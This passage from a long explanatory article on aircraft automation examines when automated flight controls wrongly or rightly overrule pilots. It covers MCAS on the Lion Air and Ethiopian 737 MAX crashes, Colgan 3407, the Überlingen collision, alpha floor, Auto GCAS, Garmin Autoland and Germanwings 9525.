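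The pilot's switches were also slower than MCAS. With the flaps up, they moved the stabilizer at its low rate, while MCAS used the high rate. The 737 measures stabilizer position in units of one degree, and 0 is fully nose-down. In one exchange on the Lion Air flight, MCAS took the stabilizer from 6.19 to 4.67 units in 6 seconds, and the captain needed 8 seconds to bring it back to 6.27. Those figures give rates of about 0.25 and 0.2 units per second, so the change over one exchange is roughly:

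Δs = 0.2 × t_pilot − 0.25 × t_MCAS

To break even, the pilot has to trim for 1.25 seconds for every second of MCAS.

Suppose the stabilizer starts at 5 units, MCAS runs for its full 10 seconds, and the pilot then trims back for 5 seconds. MCAS takes away 2.5 units and the pilot restores 1, for a net loss of 1.5. Five seconds after the pilot stops trimming, MCAS activates again. If the cycle repeats, the stabilizer is at 3.5 units after 20 seconds, 2 after 40 and 0.5 after a minute. By then the elevator can no longer hold the nose up against the much larger stabilizer.

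### The flight before the crash

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air MAX that had shown speed and altitude faults for several days. The replacement was a second-hand unit from a supplier in Florida, according to The Independent. On the next two flights, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right.

A test after installation should have revealed this. The engineer lacked the recommended equipment and used an alternative method, but didn't record the readings. KNKT found that photographs supplied as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

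The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening with the captain's stick shaker vibrating all the way. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the stabilizer repeatedly moved nose-down and the crew kept trimming it back. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them. They turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on at about 17,000 feet, saw the movements resume and turned it off again. For the remaining hour or more they moved the stabilizer with the hand-operated trim wheel.

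This crew correctly overrode the automation, but the next crew learned almost nothing about what had happened. The pilots wrote in the aircraft's log that the speed and altitude displays had disagreed and that a warning light had come on. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the log didn't mention the runaway trim. Engineers in Jakarta flushed an air-pressure line, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m.

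### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on October 29 with 189 people on board. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes.

MCAS first activated less than two minutes after take-off, when the flaps were fully up. It moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about 10 seconds. The captain called for the flaps to come out again, which disabled MCAS, though the crew apparently did not realize this. About two and a half minutes later the flaps came up again, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed at once.

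Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times. KNKT's timings add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down movement and about 120 seconds of nose-up trim from the pilots, mostly the captain. The nose-up trim lasted almost exactly 1.25 times as long as the nose-down movement, which is the ratio needed to cancel it out. The captain was therefore controlling the aircraft quite well, and the stabilizer setting had fallen only from about 6.2 to 4.8 units when he asked the first officer to take over.

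The first officer had been busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he had started reading more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked for the airspeed actions. In the published transcript, the captain does not explain how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed for three seconds as he took over, which brought the stabilizer to 5.4 units, but his later corrections were much too short.

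| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS nose-down | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabilizer (units) | Pull on the column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 | Not given |
| 39 | 3 s | 5 s | 3.4 | 65 |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 |
| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 (before his last correction) | 93 |

The first officer trimmed the nose up for about 10 seconds, while MCAS trimmed it down for 23. He would have needed about 29 seconds to counteract MCAS fully. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK. Eight seconds before the recording ended, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

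The test's three questions are easy to answer here. The pilots commanded nose-up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down, and the aircraft was not close to a stall. The override was wrong, and it did far more harm than the one at Bilbao.

#### The missing alert

The MAX should have displayed the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the readings from its two angle-of-attack vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software mistake, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 percent of airlines had chosen the indicator, but Lion Air had not. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

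The message might not have saved Flight 610, because its procedure contained no action for the crew. It would probably have been more useful the night before, when the engineers in Jakarta could have used it to trace the fault to the new vane.

#### How the Indonesian investigators divided the blame

According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT listed nine factors that contributed to the crash. It criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the airline's maintenance and both pilots. The first officer had struggled with aircraft handling in training and did not follow a checklist that could have stopped MCAS, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

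These criticisms seem fair. The previous crew had survived the same fault, so the aircraft was recoverable. But that crew had an extra pilot who was free to watch and think, and an airliner should not need an extra pilot to survive a fault like this.

### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines that pilots should respond to uncommanded stabilizer movement by using the cutout switches and then trimming by hand. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches, but their plane still crashed.

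The MAX had just left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board when its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to about 75 degrees and the captain's stick shaker started. The crew engaged the autopilot, which soon disconnected, and retracted the flaps. MCAS could then activate because the angle-of-attack reading was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were up.

MCAS first moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds, the full 2.5 degrees. The pilots briefly trimmed it back to 2.4. Five seconds after they stopped, MCAS activated again and moved it to 0.4. The pilots trimmed back to 2.3 units and then cut power to the stabilizer's motor with the cutout switches. MCAS commanded a third movement, but the stabilizer did not move.

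The cutout switches stopped the automatic trim, but the stabilizer was still about 2.3 units short of its original position. The thumb switches moved it at 0.2 units per second, so the pilots could have restored it by using them for roughly 12 more seconds before cutting the power. On the previous 737, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic trim and left the thumb switches working, but on the MAX either switch disconnected both.

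The pilots could now move the stabilizer only with the trim wheel, and the first officer could not turn it. The wheel moves the stabilizer through cables, so the pilot has to overcome the air loads on the tail by hand. These loads grow with the square of the speed, so they are about twice as large at 350 knots as at 250. The engines were still near take-off thrust and the aircraft was accelerating. Pulling on the column made the wheel even harder to turn, because a raised elevator adds to the load on the stabilizer's mechanism. Easing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but it would also have let the nose drop.

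About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches, so the crew had evidently restored the power. The inputs moved the stabilizer from 2.1 to 2.3 units. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time and moved it to 1 unit, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing everyone on board.

#### The dispute over the crew's actions

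The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) covers simulator and test-rig measurements of the force needed to turn the trim wheel. The bureau gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" due to false angle-of-attack data (quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). It did not include the crew's actions in that cause.

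The American and French investigators in the inquiry thought the Ethiopian bureau's findings were incomplete. The bureau left the US comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022), unusually, published them itself. The French BEA wanted five crew-related factors added, including the failure to follow the stall recovery procedure when the stick shaker started, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. The BEA thought the crew's "inadequate actions" mattered most before the first MCAS activation, as quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

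The BEA also criticised the airline's training. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that Ethiopian Airlines had sent out the new instructions through an electronic document system that could not confirm whether pilots had read and understood them. John Lauber, who had defended Airbus's hard limits in 1999, told AviationPros that ignoring the other factors meant missing important safety lessons.

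In January 2023, the NTSB (2023) objected to several more findings, including one about the vane. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault that dated from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had hit the vane.

Each country involved in the investigation had an interest to protect. Ethiopia was investigating its own national airline, and the aircraft was made in the United States. France had less reason to defend Boeing, Airbus's main competitor, so the BEA's agreement with the NTSB carries some weight. The BEA is probably right that lower thrust and a more orderly response to the stick shaker would have considerably improved the crew's chances.

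Still, the crew's errors aren't comparable to the design's. The false stall warning from the stick shaker was distracting, but the Lion Air aircraft stayed flyable as long as MCAS was off. The Ethiopian report called the MCAS activation "unrecoverable", which seems too strong for the first minute, when 12 more seconds of electric trim might have been enough. The description is fair for the period after the cutout, when the aircraft was speeding up and the trim wheel was stuck.

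### The assumption that pilots would respond in seconds

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that the crew would respond within three seconds, and it never tested repeated activations in a simulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Because Boeing expected the crew to fix the problem, it rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two levels below catastrophic. That rating made it easier to justify using a single sensor.

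In three seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer by about 0.75 degrees, which a pilot could easily counter with the column. On both accident flights, the pilots first trimmed nose-up 11 or 12 seconds after MCAS started, when it had already finished moving the stabilizer by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees. Even after plenty of practice, the Lion Air captain let the later activations run for four to five seconds on average.

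Repeated activations did not appear dangerous in theory because Boeing also assumed that pilots would fully trim the aircraft after each one. If every activation began from a balanced aircraft, the tenth would be no worse than the first. The Lion Air captain came close to doing this for five minutes, but it took nearly all his attention. The first officer did not trim fully, and the aircraft crashed within about a minute.

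The three-second figure might have been reasonable for a stabilizer that simply started moving on a quiet flight, but the false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker and corrupted the speed and height displays. The resulting messages pointed the Lion Air crew towards an airspeed problem. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands after the flaps came up for the second time. Each one stopped when a pilot trimmed, so the fault didn't look like a classic runaway, in which the stabilizer keeps moving.

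The stabilizer also moves by itself on a 737 that is working normally. The older Speed Trim Function adjusts it during many take-offs and climbs to help hold the speed the pilots have set, so they were used to seeing the trim wheel turn.

Like the SAS pilots at Gottröra, the Lion Air pilots faced a function that nobody had told them about. The Ethiopian pilots had received instructions about the fault, but they still had to find the right moment to use the switches while the stick shaker was running and the aircraft was accelerating.

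### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for about 20 months while Boeing changed it. In a statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS:

- It turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- A pilot can always overcome its maximum movement with the control column.

With the first change, a single bad vane causes MCAS to switch off. The loss is minor because the aircraft rarely needs this handling aid. Comparing two sensors would not help if both failed in the same way, as the vanes on the Lufthansa A321 did, but the other two changes would limit the damage. With only one activation, nose-down trim can't build up as it did when the Lion Air first officer was flying.

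The redesign's limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer matters most for pilots' final authority. The original MCAS could move the stabilizer beyond what the elevator could counter, and pilots could override it only if they knew which switches to use and when. After the redesign, they can counter MCAS just by pulling back on the control column. Boeing also added MCAS to its manuals and training.

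Boeing said these changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. That claim is probably justified for MCAS itself, since a repeat would require several independent safeguards to fail. The changes did less to address the false warnings that had overwhelmed both crews.

### The 2020 law and the changes still to come

In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the act added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluations of human factors, meaning how real crews use and respond to a design. These requirements addressed the weakest part of the MCAS assessment, which had relied on an untested assumption about pilots.

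The law also set a deadline for new aircraft to have a more modern crew alerting system. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached. In December 2022, Congress extended it for both models on condition that the whole MAX fleet receive safety improvements within three years of the MAX 10's certification, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA to evaluate new cockpit alert system for Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2025).

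The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) names two improvements: a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each angle-of-attack vane behaves as expected in a particular phase of flight. The system is sometimes described as a third source of angle-of-attack data, although the aircraft still has only two vanes. At take-off, for example, the vanes should briefly swing to a high value as the nose comes up, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. Another monitor checks for signs of a bird strike, which can push a vane to a very high reading and cut the current to its heater. If a vane fails a check, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default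 value, and the pilots see a message naming the left or right vane.

This improves on comparing two sensors because it can identify the faulty one. In principle, it could also catch two vanes that fail together. The Lion Air vane, which read 21 degrees too high, should have failed the check for a near-zero reading after take-off. Boeing says its engineers searched several million 737 flight records and that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This is encouraging, but Boeing was testing its own design against past failures.

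As part of its support for the MAX's return to service, Canada's regulator required Boeing to provide the warning switch. It thought the constant noise and vibration of a false stick shaker warning made it harder for pilots to fly safely. If a false reading gets past the monitors, the crew can still silence the shaker and work through a checklist without the distraction.

The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerting system. It certified the MAX 10 on October 20, which set the deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From October 2027, a newly built MAX of any version will need both improvements to receive its airworthiness certificate, and from October 2029 no MAX may fly without them. Boeing plans to make the new angle-of-attack system standard on new aircraft and to offer a retrofit for those already in service.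 Until airlines install the retrofit, those aircraft can keep flying with the redesigned MCAS but without the five monitors.

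## When the machine was right and the crew was wrong

The Lion Air pilots pulled back against automation that was lowering the nose even though the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. Nearly ten years earlier, a captain approaching Buffalo, New York, had also pulled back against an automatic nose-down command, but his aircraft had stalled.

### Colgan 3407

On the night of February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400, a twin-engine turboprop, was approaching Buffalo in icing conditions with 49 people on board. A cockpit switch was set to trigger the stall warning at a speed about 15 knots higher than usual, to allow for ice on the wings. This called for a landing speed of 138 knots, but the crew had set 118, the speed for an aircraft without ice. The captain reduced engine power almost to idle to slow down. For 18 seconds, a rising red and black marker on both speed displays showed that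 the aircraft was getting close to the stall warning, and neither pilot reacted.

At 10:16:27 p.m. the stick shaker came on at 131 knots and the autopilot disconnected. According to the NTSB, the aircraft was still about 20 knots above its stall speed. The captain pulled back with 37 pounds of force and added less than full power. The angle of attack rose from 8 to 13 degrees and the load factor from 1 to about 1.4 g.

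That pull caused the stall. Stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so an aircraft that stalls at about 110 knots in level flight stalls at about 130 knots (110 × √1.4) in a 1.4 g pull. The Q400 had slowed to 125 knots. It rolled 45 degrees to the left, and seven seconds after the warning the stick pusher moved the column forward to lower the nose.

| Time (p.m.) | Angle of attack when the pusher came on | Captain's pull afterwards | What the aircraft did next |
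|---|---|---|---|
| 10:16:34 | 18° | 41 pounds | Rolled 105° to the right |
| 10:16:40 | 21° | 90 pounds | Rolled 35° left, then 100° right |
| 10:16:50 | 22° | 160 pounds | Hit a house about four seconds later |

Overpowering the pusher took 80 pounds of force at first and then a steady 66. By those figures, the captain's first pull was too weak to overpower it, but the second and third were strong enough. The column never moved forward of its neutral position after the stick shaker started. Everyone on board and one person in the house died.

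The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's "inappropriate response to the activation of the stick shaker", and found that fighting the pusher had made the situation worse. It said only that the pusher might have saved the aircraft, which had slowed to about 100 knots by then and had started from only 2,300 feet above sea level. The first officer had also begun retracting the flaps without being asked, which raised the stalling speed further.

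The captain had a much better chance of recovering in the seven seconds before the pusher came on. Another Colgan crew later made the same mistake with the switch while approaching Burlington, Vermont. When the stick shaker came on, that captain pushed forward, applied full power and landed normally.

Pulling against a stick pusher is a common mistake. A Colgan check airman estimated that about 75 percent of pilots who met the pusher in a simulator tried to override it. This is one instructor's impression, but the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet had done the same thing in 2004. Airline training at the time covered only the approach to a stall, and it taught pilots to recover with as little loss of height as possible, even though a stalled aircraft has to lose height to recover.

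A stick pusher that no pilot could overpower would have given the Colgan aircraft a better chance, but crews would then be unable to override it if a failed sensor triggered it wrongly.

### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and gives crews instructions called resolution advisories. The two systems coordinate their first advisories so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

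TCAS issued spoken commands and showed them on a display, but it could not override the pilots because it could not move the controls.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes how the pilots received contradictory instructions. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while part of the radar system and the main telephone lines were down for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, began telling the Tupolev crew to descend.

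The Tupolev crew started down seven seconds later, in the same second that TCAS issued an advisory for them to climb and for the Boeing to descend. A copilot with no duties on the flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller knew nothing about the advisory and repeated his instruction. The Boeing crew followed their own advisory and reported it by radio, but the controller was dealing with another aircraft and did not register the report. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

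Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories. A rough calculation supports this. The advisories told one crew to climb and the other to descend, each at 1,500 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have moved apart at 50 feet per second. If both crews had taken five seconds to respond, 31 seconds would have remained, and the aircraft would have ended up about 1,500 feet apart, or a little less, since an aircraft takes time to reach that rate.

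The controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended. The Tupolev crew's choice was wrong only because the Boeing crew were following TCAS, and the Tupolev crew did not know that.

The rules and manuals gave the Tupolev's pilots poor guidance. International procedures left pilots free to use their own judgement, the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection. BFU concluded that TCAS works only if every crew follows its advisories at once. It agreed that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

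TCAS also had a weakness. It could reverse an advisory if a crew did the opposite, but only under strict conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended too close together to meet those conditions. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that would have reversed the advisories in time, provided the Boeing crew had followed its new advisory.

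#### How often crews follow TCAS

Pilots still disregard many advisories. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski examined nine million flight hours and classified only 38 percent of advisories as followed. For another 58 percent, crews either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of them incorrectly.

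Pilots responded particularly poorly to advisories to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reported that no more than 30 percent of responses to these were correct, and that up to 22 percent were the opposite of what the advisory instructed. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed. The opposite responses are more worrying, because descending towards the other aircraft is much more dangerous than climbing too slowly.

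These numbers don't show how often the crew was wrong about the danger. Some pilots probably saw the other aircraft and judged that it would miss them. Eurocontrol acknowledges that its study can't directly measure the effect on safety. But a pilot who sees an aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev crew that the traffic was ahead to their right, but the Boeing was to their left.

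Airbus now offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director, which helps crews fly the advisory accurately. The autopilot can carry out the manoeuvre, and the pilots can still disconnect it.

### Alpha floor at Tel Aviv

Alpha floor, an automatic full-thrust function on the A300 and A320, worsened the pitch-up of an A300 at Nagoya. It was more useful when an Air France A320 carrying 155 people approached Tel Aviv on April 3, 2012, though this was not a simple case of automation rescuing the aircraft.

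The crew had chosen a descent mode that kept the engines at idle, and both pilots wrongly thought the autothrust would hold their speed. BEA's *Deviation below manoeuvring airspeed on final, go-around, triggering of Alpha Floor protection* (2013) reports that in the last turn the copilot, who was flying by hand, raised the nose for about ten seconds while the flight director indicated that she should lower it. The speed fell from 135 to 122 knots, 16 below the approach speed, and the angle of attack doubled to 10.9 degrees.

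An automatic "speed, speed, speed" warning sounded. The copilot began a go-around by moving the thrust levers to TOGA, but did not announce it. The captain still expected to land and briefly pushed his sidestick forward, but this did not affect the flight path. Alpha floor came on about two seconds later and commanded the full thrust that the copilot had already selected.

The warning therefore did more than alpha floor to prevent a stall. Alpha floor was still a valuable backup, because it would have added the thrust only a couple of seconds later if the copilot had not reacted. Five days later, another Air France crew became too slow on the same approach. They added thrust as soon as the warning sounded, and alpha floor did not activate.

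At Tel Aviv, alpha floor then locked the engines at full thrust. The copilot pulled the levers back to their climb setting, but this had no effect and neither pilot understood why. The aircraft climbed 300 feet above the published go-around height and accelerated to 223 knots, 8 knots above the limit for its flaps. Pulling the levers all the way to idle finally disconnected the autothrust and released the lock. The automation had correctly applied full thrust at 122 knots, but it kept applying it at 200, when the aircraft no longer needed it. The crew made a second approach and landed safely.

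### The fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force has fitted aircraft with a system that takes the controls from pilots who are about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed this Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which was first used on the F-16. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

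Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored terrain map. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. The system intervenes only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground. It then flies the recovery, usually by rolling the wings level and pulling about 5 g, and returns control to the pilot.

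It can wait this long because a computer needs almost no time to react. By the pull-out formula given earlier for the A320, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 450 knots loses about 590 feet in a 5 g recovery, plus 380 feet for every second before the recovery starts. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to come 760 feet higher. Pilots on a low attack run often go below that height on purpose, so they would hear many unnecessary warnings.

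The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter command, also states that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting their attacks, and it would then save nobody.

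Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, though it needs no action from them to work, as Defence Blog notes. On the F-16, the pilot interrupts a recovery by holding down a paddle switch on the stick. An unconscious pilot can't do this, and a pilot who hasn't noticed the ground has no reason to.

The highest published count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither page is dated, but the lower count is probably just older. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these F-16 crashes. It moved the technology to the F-35 in 2019.

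These counts come from the system's developers, but they are more convincing than most claims about accidents that didn't happen. Auto GCAS waits so long to act that few of the pilots it rescued would have had time to recover by themselves. In its first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", its programme manager told Air Force Magazine. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes an even clearer case, in which high g-forces had made a trainee pilot lose consciousness.

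An airliner, limited to 2.5 g, would lose about 1,530 feet in the same dive, so an automatic recovery would have to begin roughly two and a half seconds earlier than in the F-16. The pilots might still act during those seconds, and the system would have to override them on weaker evidence.

### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft, choose an airport, fly there, make radio calls and land. A pilot or passenger can start it with a red button, or it can start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot seems incapacitated. More than 1,700 aircraft have it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

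Its first use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely.

Autoland's automated radio message reported "pilot incapacitation", but neither pilot was incapacitated, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). The aircraft's operator said that both were conscious, chose to leave the system on and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator described the emergency system as all or nothing, so the pilots could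 not easily keep some of its help while doing the rest of the flying themselves.

The FAA said only that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that the system was activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). The account of the pilots' decision therefore comes mainly from the operator, which had some interest in showing that its crew stayed in control. The account is still plausible, because oxygen masks would have kept the pilots conscious and a pilot can deactivate Autoland.

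The automation was wrong about the pilots' condition, but its actions were still useful. The mistaken activation did little harm because the pilots could cancel it and had several minutes to decide. Lack of oxygen can also impair pilots without their noticing, so it's sensible for the system to engage first and let a healthy crew switch it off.

### Germanwings 9525

All these systems were designed for pilots who want to survive. On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board when the captain left the cockpit. The copilot locked him out and changed the altitude selected on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The aircraft descended steadily for about ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone. French investigators concluded that the copilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

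The automation carried out the copilot's command because it was an ordinary one. The aircraft stayed within its limits of speed, bank and angle of attack, so the A320's envelope protections did not activate. The terrain warning sounded, but the warning system, like TCAS at Überlingen, could not take control of the aircraft.

People would understandably want a machine that could block this descent. The aircraft had a terrain database and position data, and there is no good reason for an airliner to descend to 100 feet above sea level over the Alps. The machine would also have had ten minutes to act, far more than Auto GCAS ever has. Making the autopilot reject altitudes below the surrounding terrain would have been a fairly simple change.

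But a pilot could defeat that change by disconnecting the autopilot and flying down by hand. Auto GCAS would not stop a determined pilot either, because it has an override. A passenger could press Garmin's red button, but the pilot could cancel the landing. To stop a hostile pilot, a system would have to be impossible to switch off from the cockpit and would have to control the engines, since a pilot could shut them down.

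Letting the machine overrule a mistaken crew would give it final authority over every other crew as well. In the Hudson River ditching, the captain deliberately descended towards the water while terrain alerts sounded. A machine that prevented him from doing so would have been disastrous. False data could also trigger an unwanted recovery that the crew could not stop. Giving the override to people on the ground would reduce this danger, but it would create a new target for attackers and would fail if the radio link did.

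Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep hijackers out, but on the Germanwings flight the door kept out the captain, who might have saved the aircraft. A system that can block pilots' commands could also stop the people trying to prevent a crash. It is probably still worth having if it blocks only plainly senseless autopilot settings and leaves manual control alone. It would then make an attack harder without preventing an honest crew from taking control, though it might not have stopped the Germanwings copilot.

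### Saves that leave no report

Most incidents in which automation saves a flight never get a public report. The Tel Aviv incident did, but the cockpit voice recording was no longer available by the time BEA heard about it. A few weeks earlier, Air France had sent its pilots a bulletin about five other visual approaches on which crews had become too slow. Those cases became public only because BEA mentioned the bulletin in its report.

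This can badly distort the record. Suppose investigators examine every harmful override but only a fraction r of the saves. If there are H harmful overrides and S saves, the share of harmful ones in the published reports is:

H/(H + rS)

In an invented example, automation makes one harmful override for every 20 saves, so about 5 percent of its interventions are harmful. If investigators report on every harmful override but only one save in 20, harmful overrides make up 50 percent of the published cases. A protection that usually helps could therefore appear to do harm half the time.

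Reports of saves can be misleading too. A manufacturer might count the Tel Aviv incident as a success for alpha floor, although the copilot had already selected full thrust. Developers also have more reason to publish their systems' rescues than their unwanted activations. The public counts for Auto GCAS include the number of pilots saved but not the number of unnecessary pull-ups.

The best data are on TCAS because analysts don't have to rely on pilots' reports. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, which capture uneventful encounters as well as dangerous ones. They also found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic alerts without resolution advisories. A study based only on the advisories that crews received would miss those aircraft.

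Even with good data, it's hard to say how many TCAS advisories are wrong. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, studied US advisories between aircraft 500 or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Some aviation organisations wanted fewer of these alerts because they seemed unnecessary. An advisory like this may be a nuisance if both aircraft hold their heights, but it could prevent a collision if one doesn't, and TCAS has to issue it before anyone knows which will happen.

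There seems to be no comparable public count for alpha protection or alpha floor. Airlines record such events in their flight-data monitoring programmes but publish little of the data. Figures on false activations come mainly from accident investigations. Australian investigators, for example, counted how often the fault behind the Qantas pitch-downs had occurred. That count covers one fault in one type of unit, so it doesn't measure how often envelope protections in general act on bad data.

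## Why crews are surprised and how they regain control

A crew can have all the switches it needs to stop the automation and still not use them in time. Typically, the automation changes mode or acts on data the pilot can't see, and the pilot first notices a problem when the aircraft doesn't respond to commands as expected. Researchers call this automation surprise. A common cause, as at Nagoya, is mode confusion, in which the pilot is wrong about which mode is active or what that mode will do.

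Pilots can flip a switch in about a second, but noticing the problem and working out which switch to flip can take much longer. Most of the research concerns those two steps.

### Disagreements about facts, meaning and action

Wen's *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (2023) is mainly about industrial plants, but its analysis fits cockpits well. An operator and an automated system can observe different values, interpret the same values differently, or take different actions. Different observations typically lead to different interpretations and then different actions, but a conflict can also start at interpretation or action.

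The conflict between crew and automation had a different cause on Lufthansa 1829, at Bilbao and at Nagoya, and better sensors would have helped only the Lufthansa crew. On that flight, two frozen vanes gave the computers a false angle of attack. At Bilbao, the readings were right, but the computers treated a gust as the start of a stall. At Nagoya, the autopilots were flying a go-around while the first officer was trying to land.

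Wen measures a disagreement about facts by subtracting the human's observation from the automation's. Each observation is the true value x plus an error, e, so the true value cancels out:

(x + e_automation) − (x + e_human) = e_automation − e_human

The pilot's map and the autopilot can agree even when both are wrong, because they may use the same satellite navigation receiver. If someone transmits false signals, a practice called spoofing, both can have the same error.

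Pilots who agree with the automation may be accepting its error. In the simulator experiment *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), novices often kept trusting the GPS when other indications visibly contradicted it, even though the student pilots reported less confidence. Experienced pilots were more cautious and more likely to radio for help when unsure, but they too could fall back on biased reasoning when the cues were unclear.

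### What airline pilots knew about their autopilot

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had considerable experience on the type, and six were finishing their training for it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor playing the other pilot and air traffic control. During the flight, the researchers introduced tasks, failures and questions designed to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

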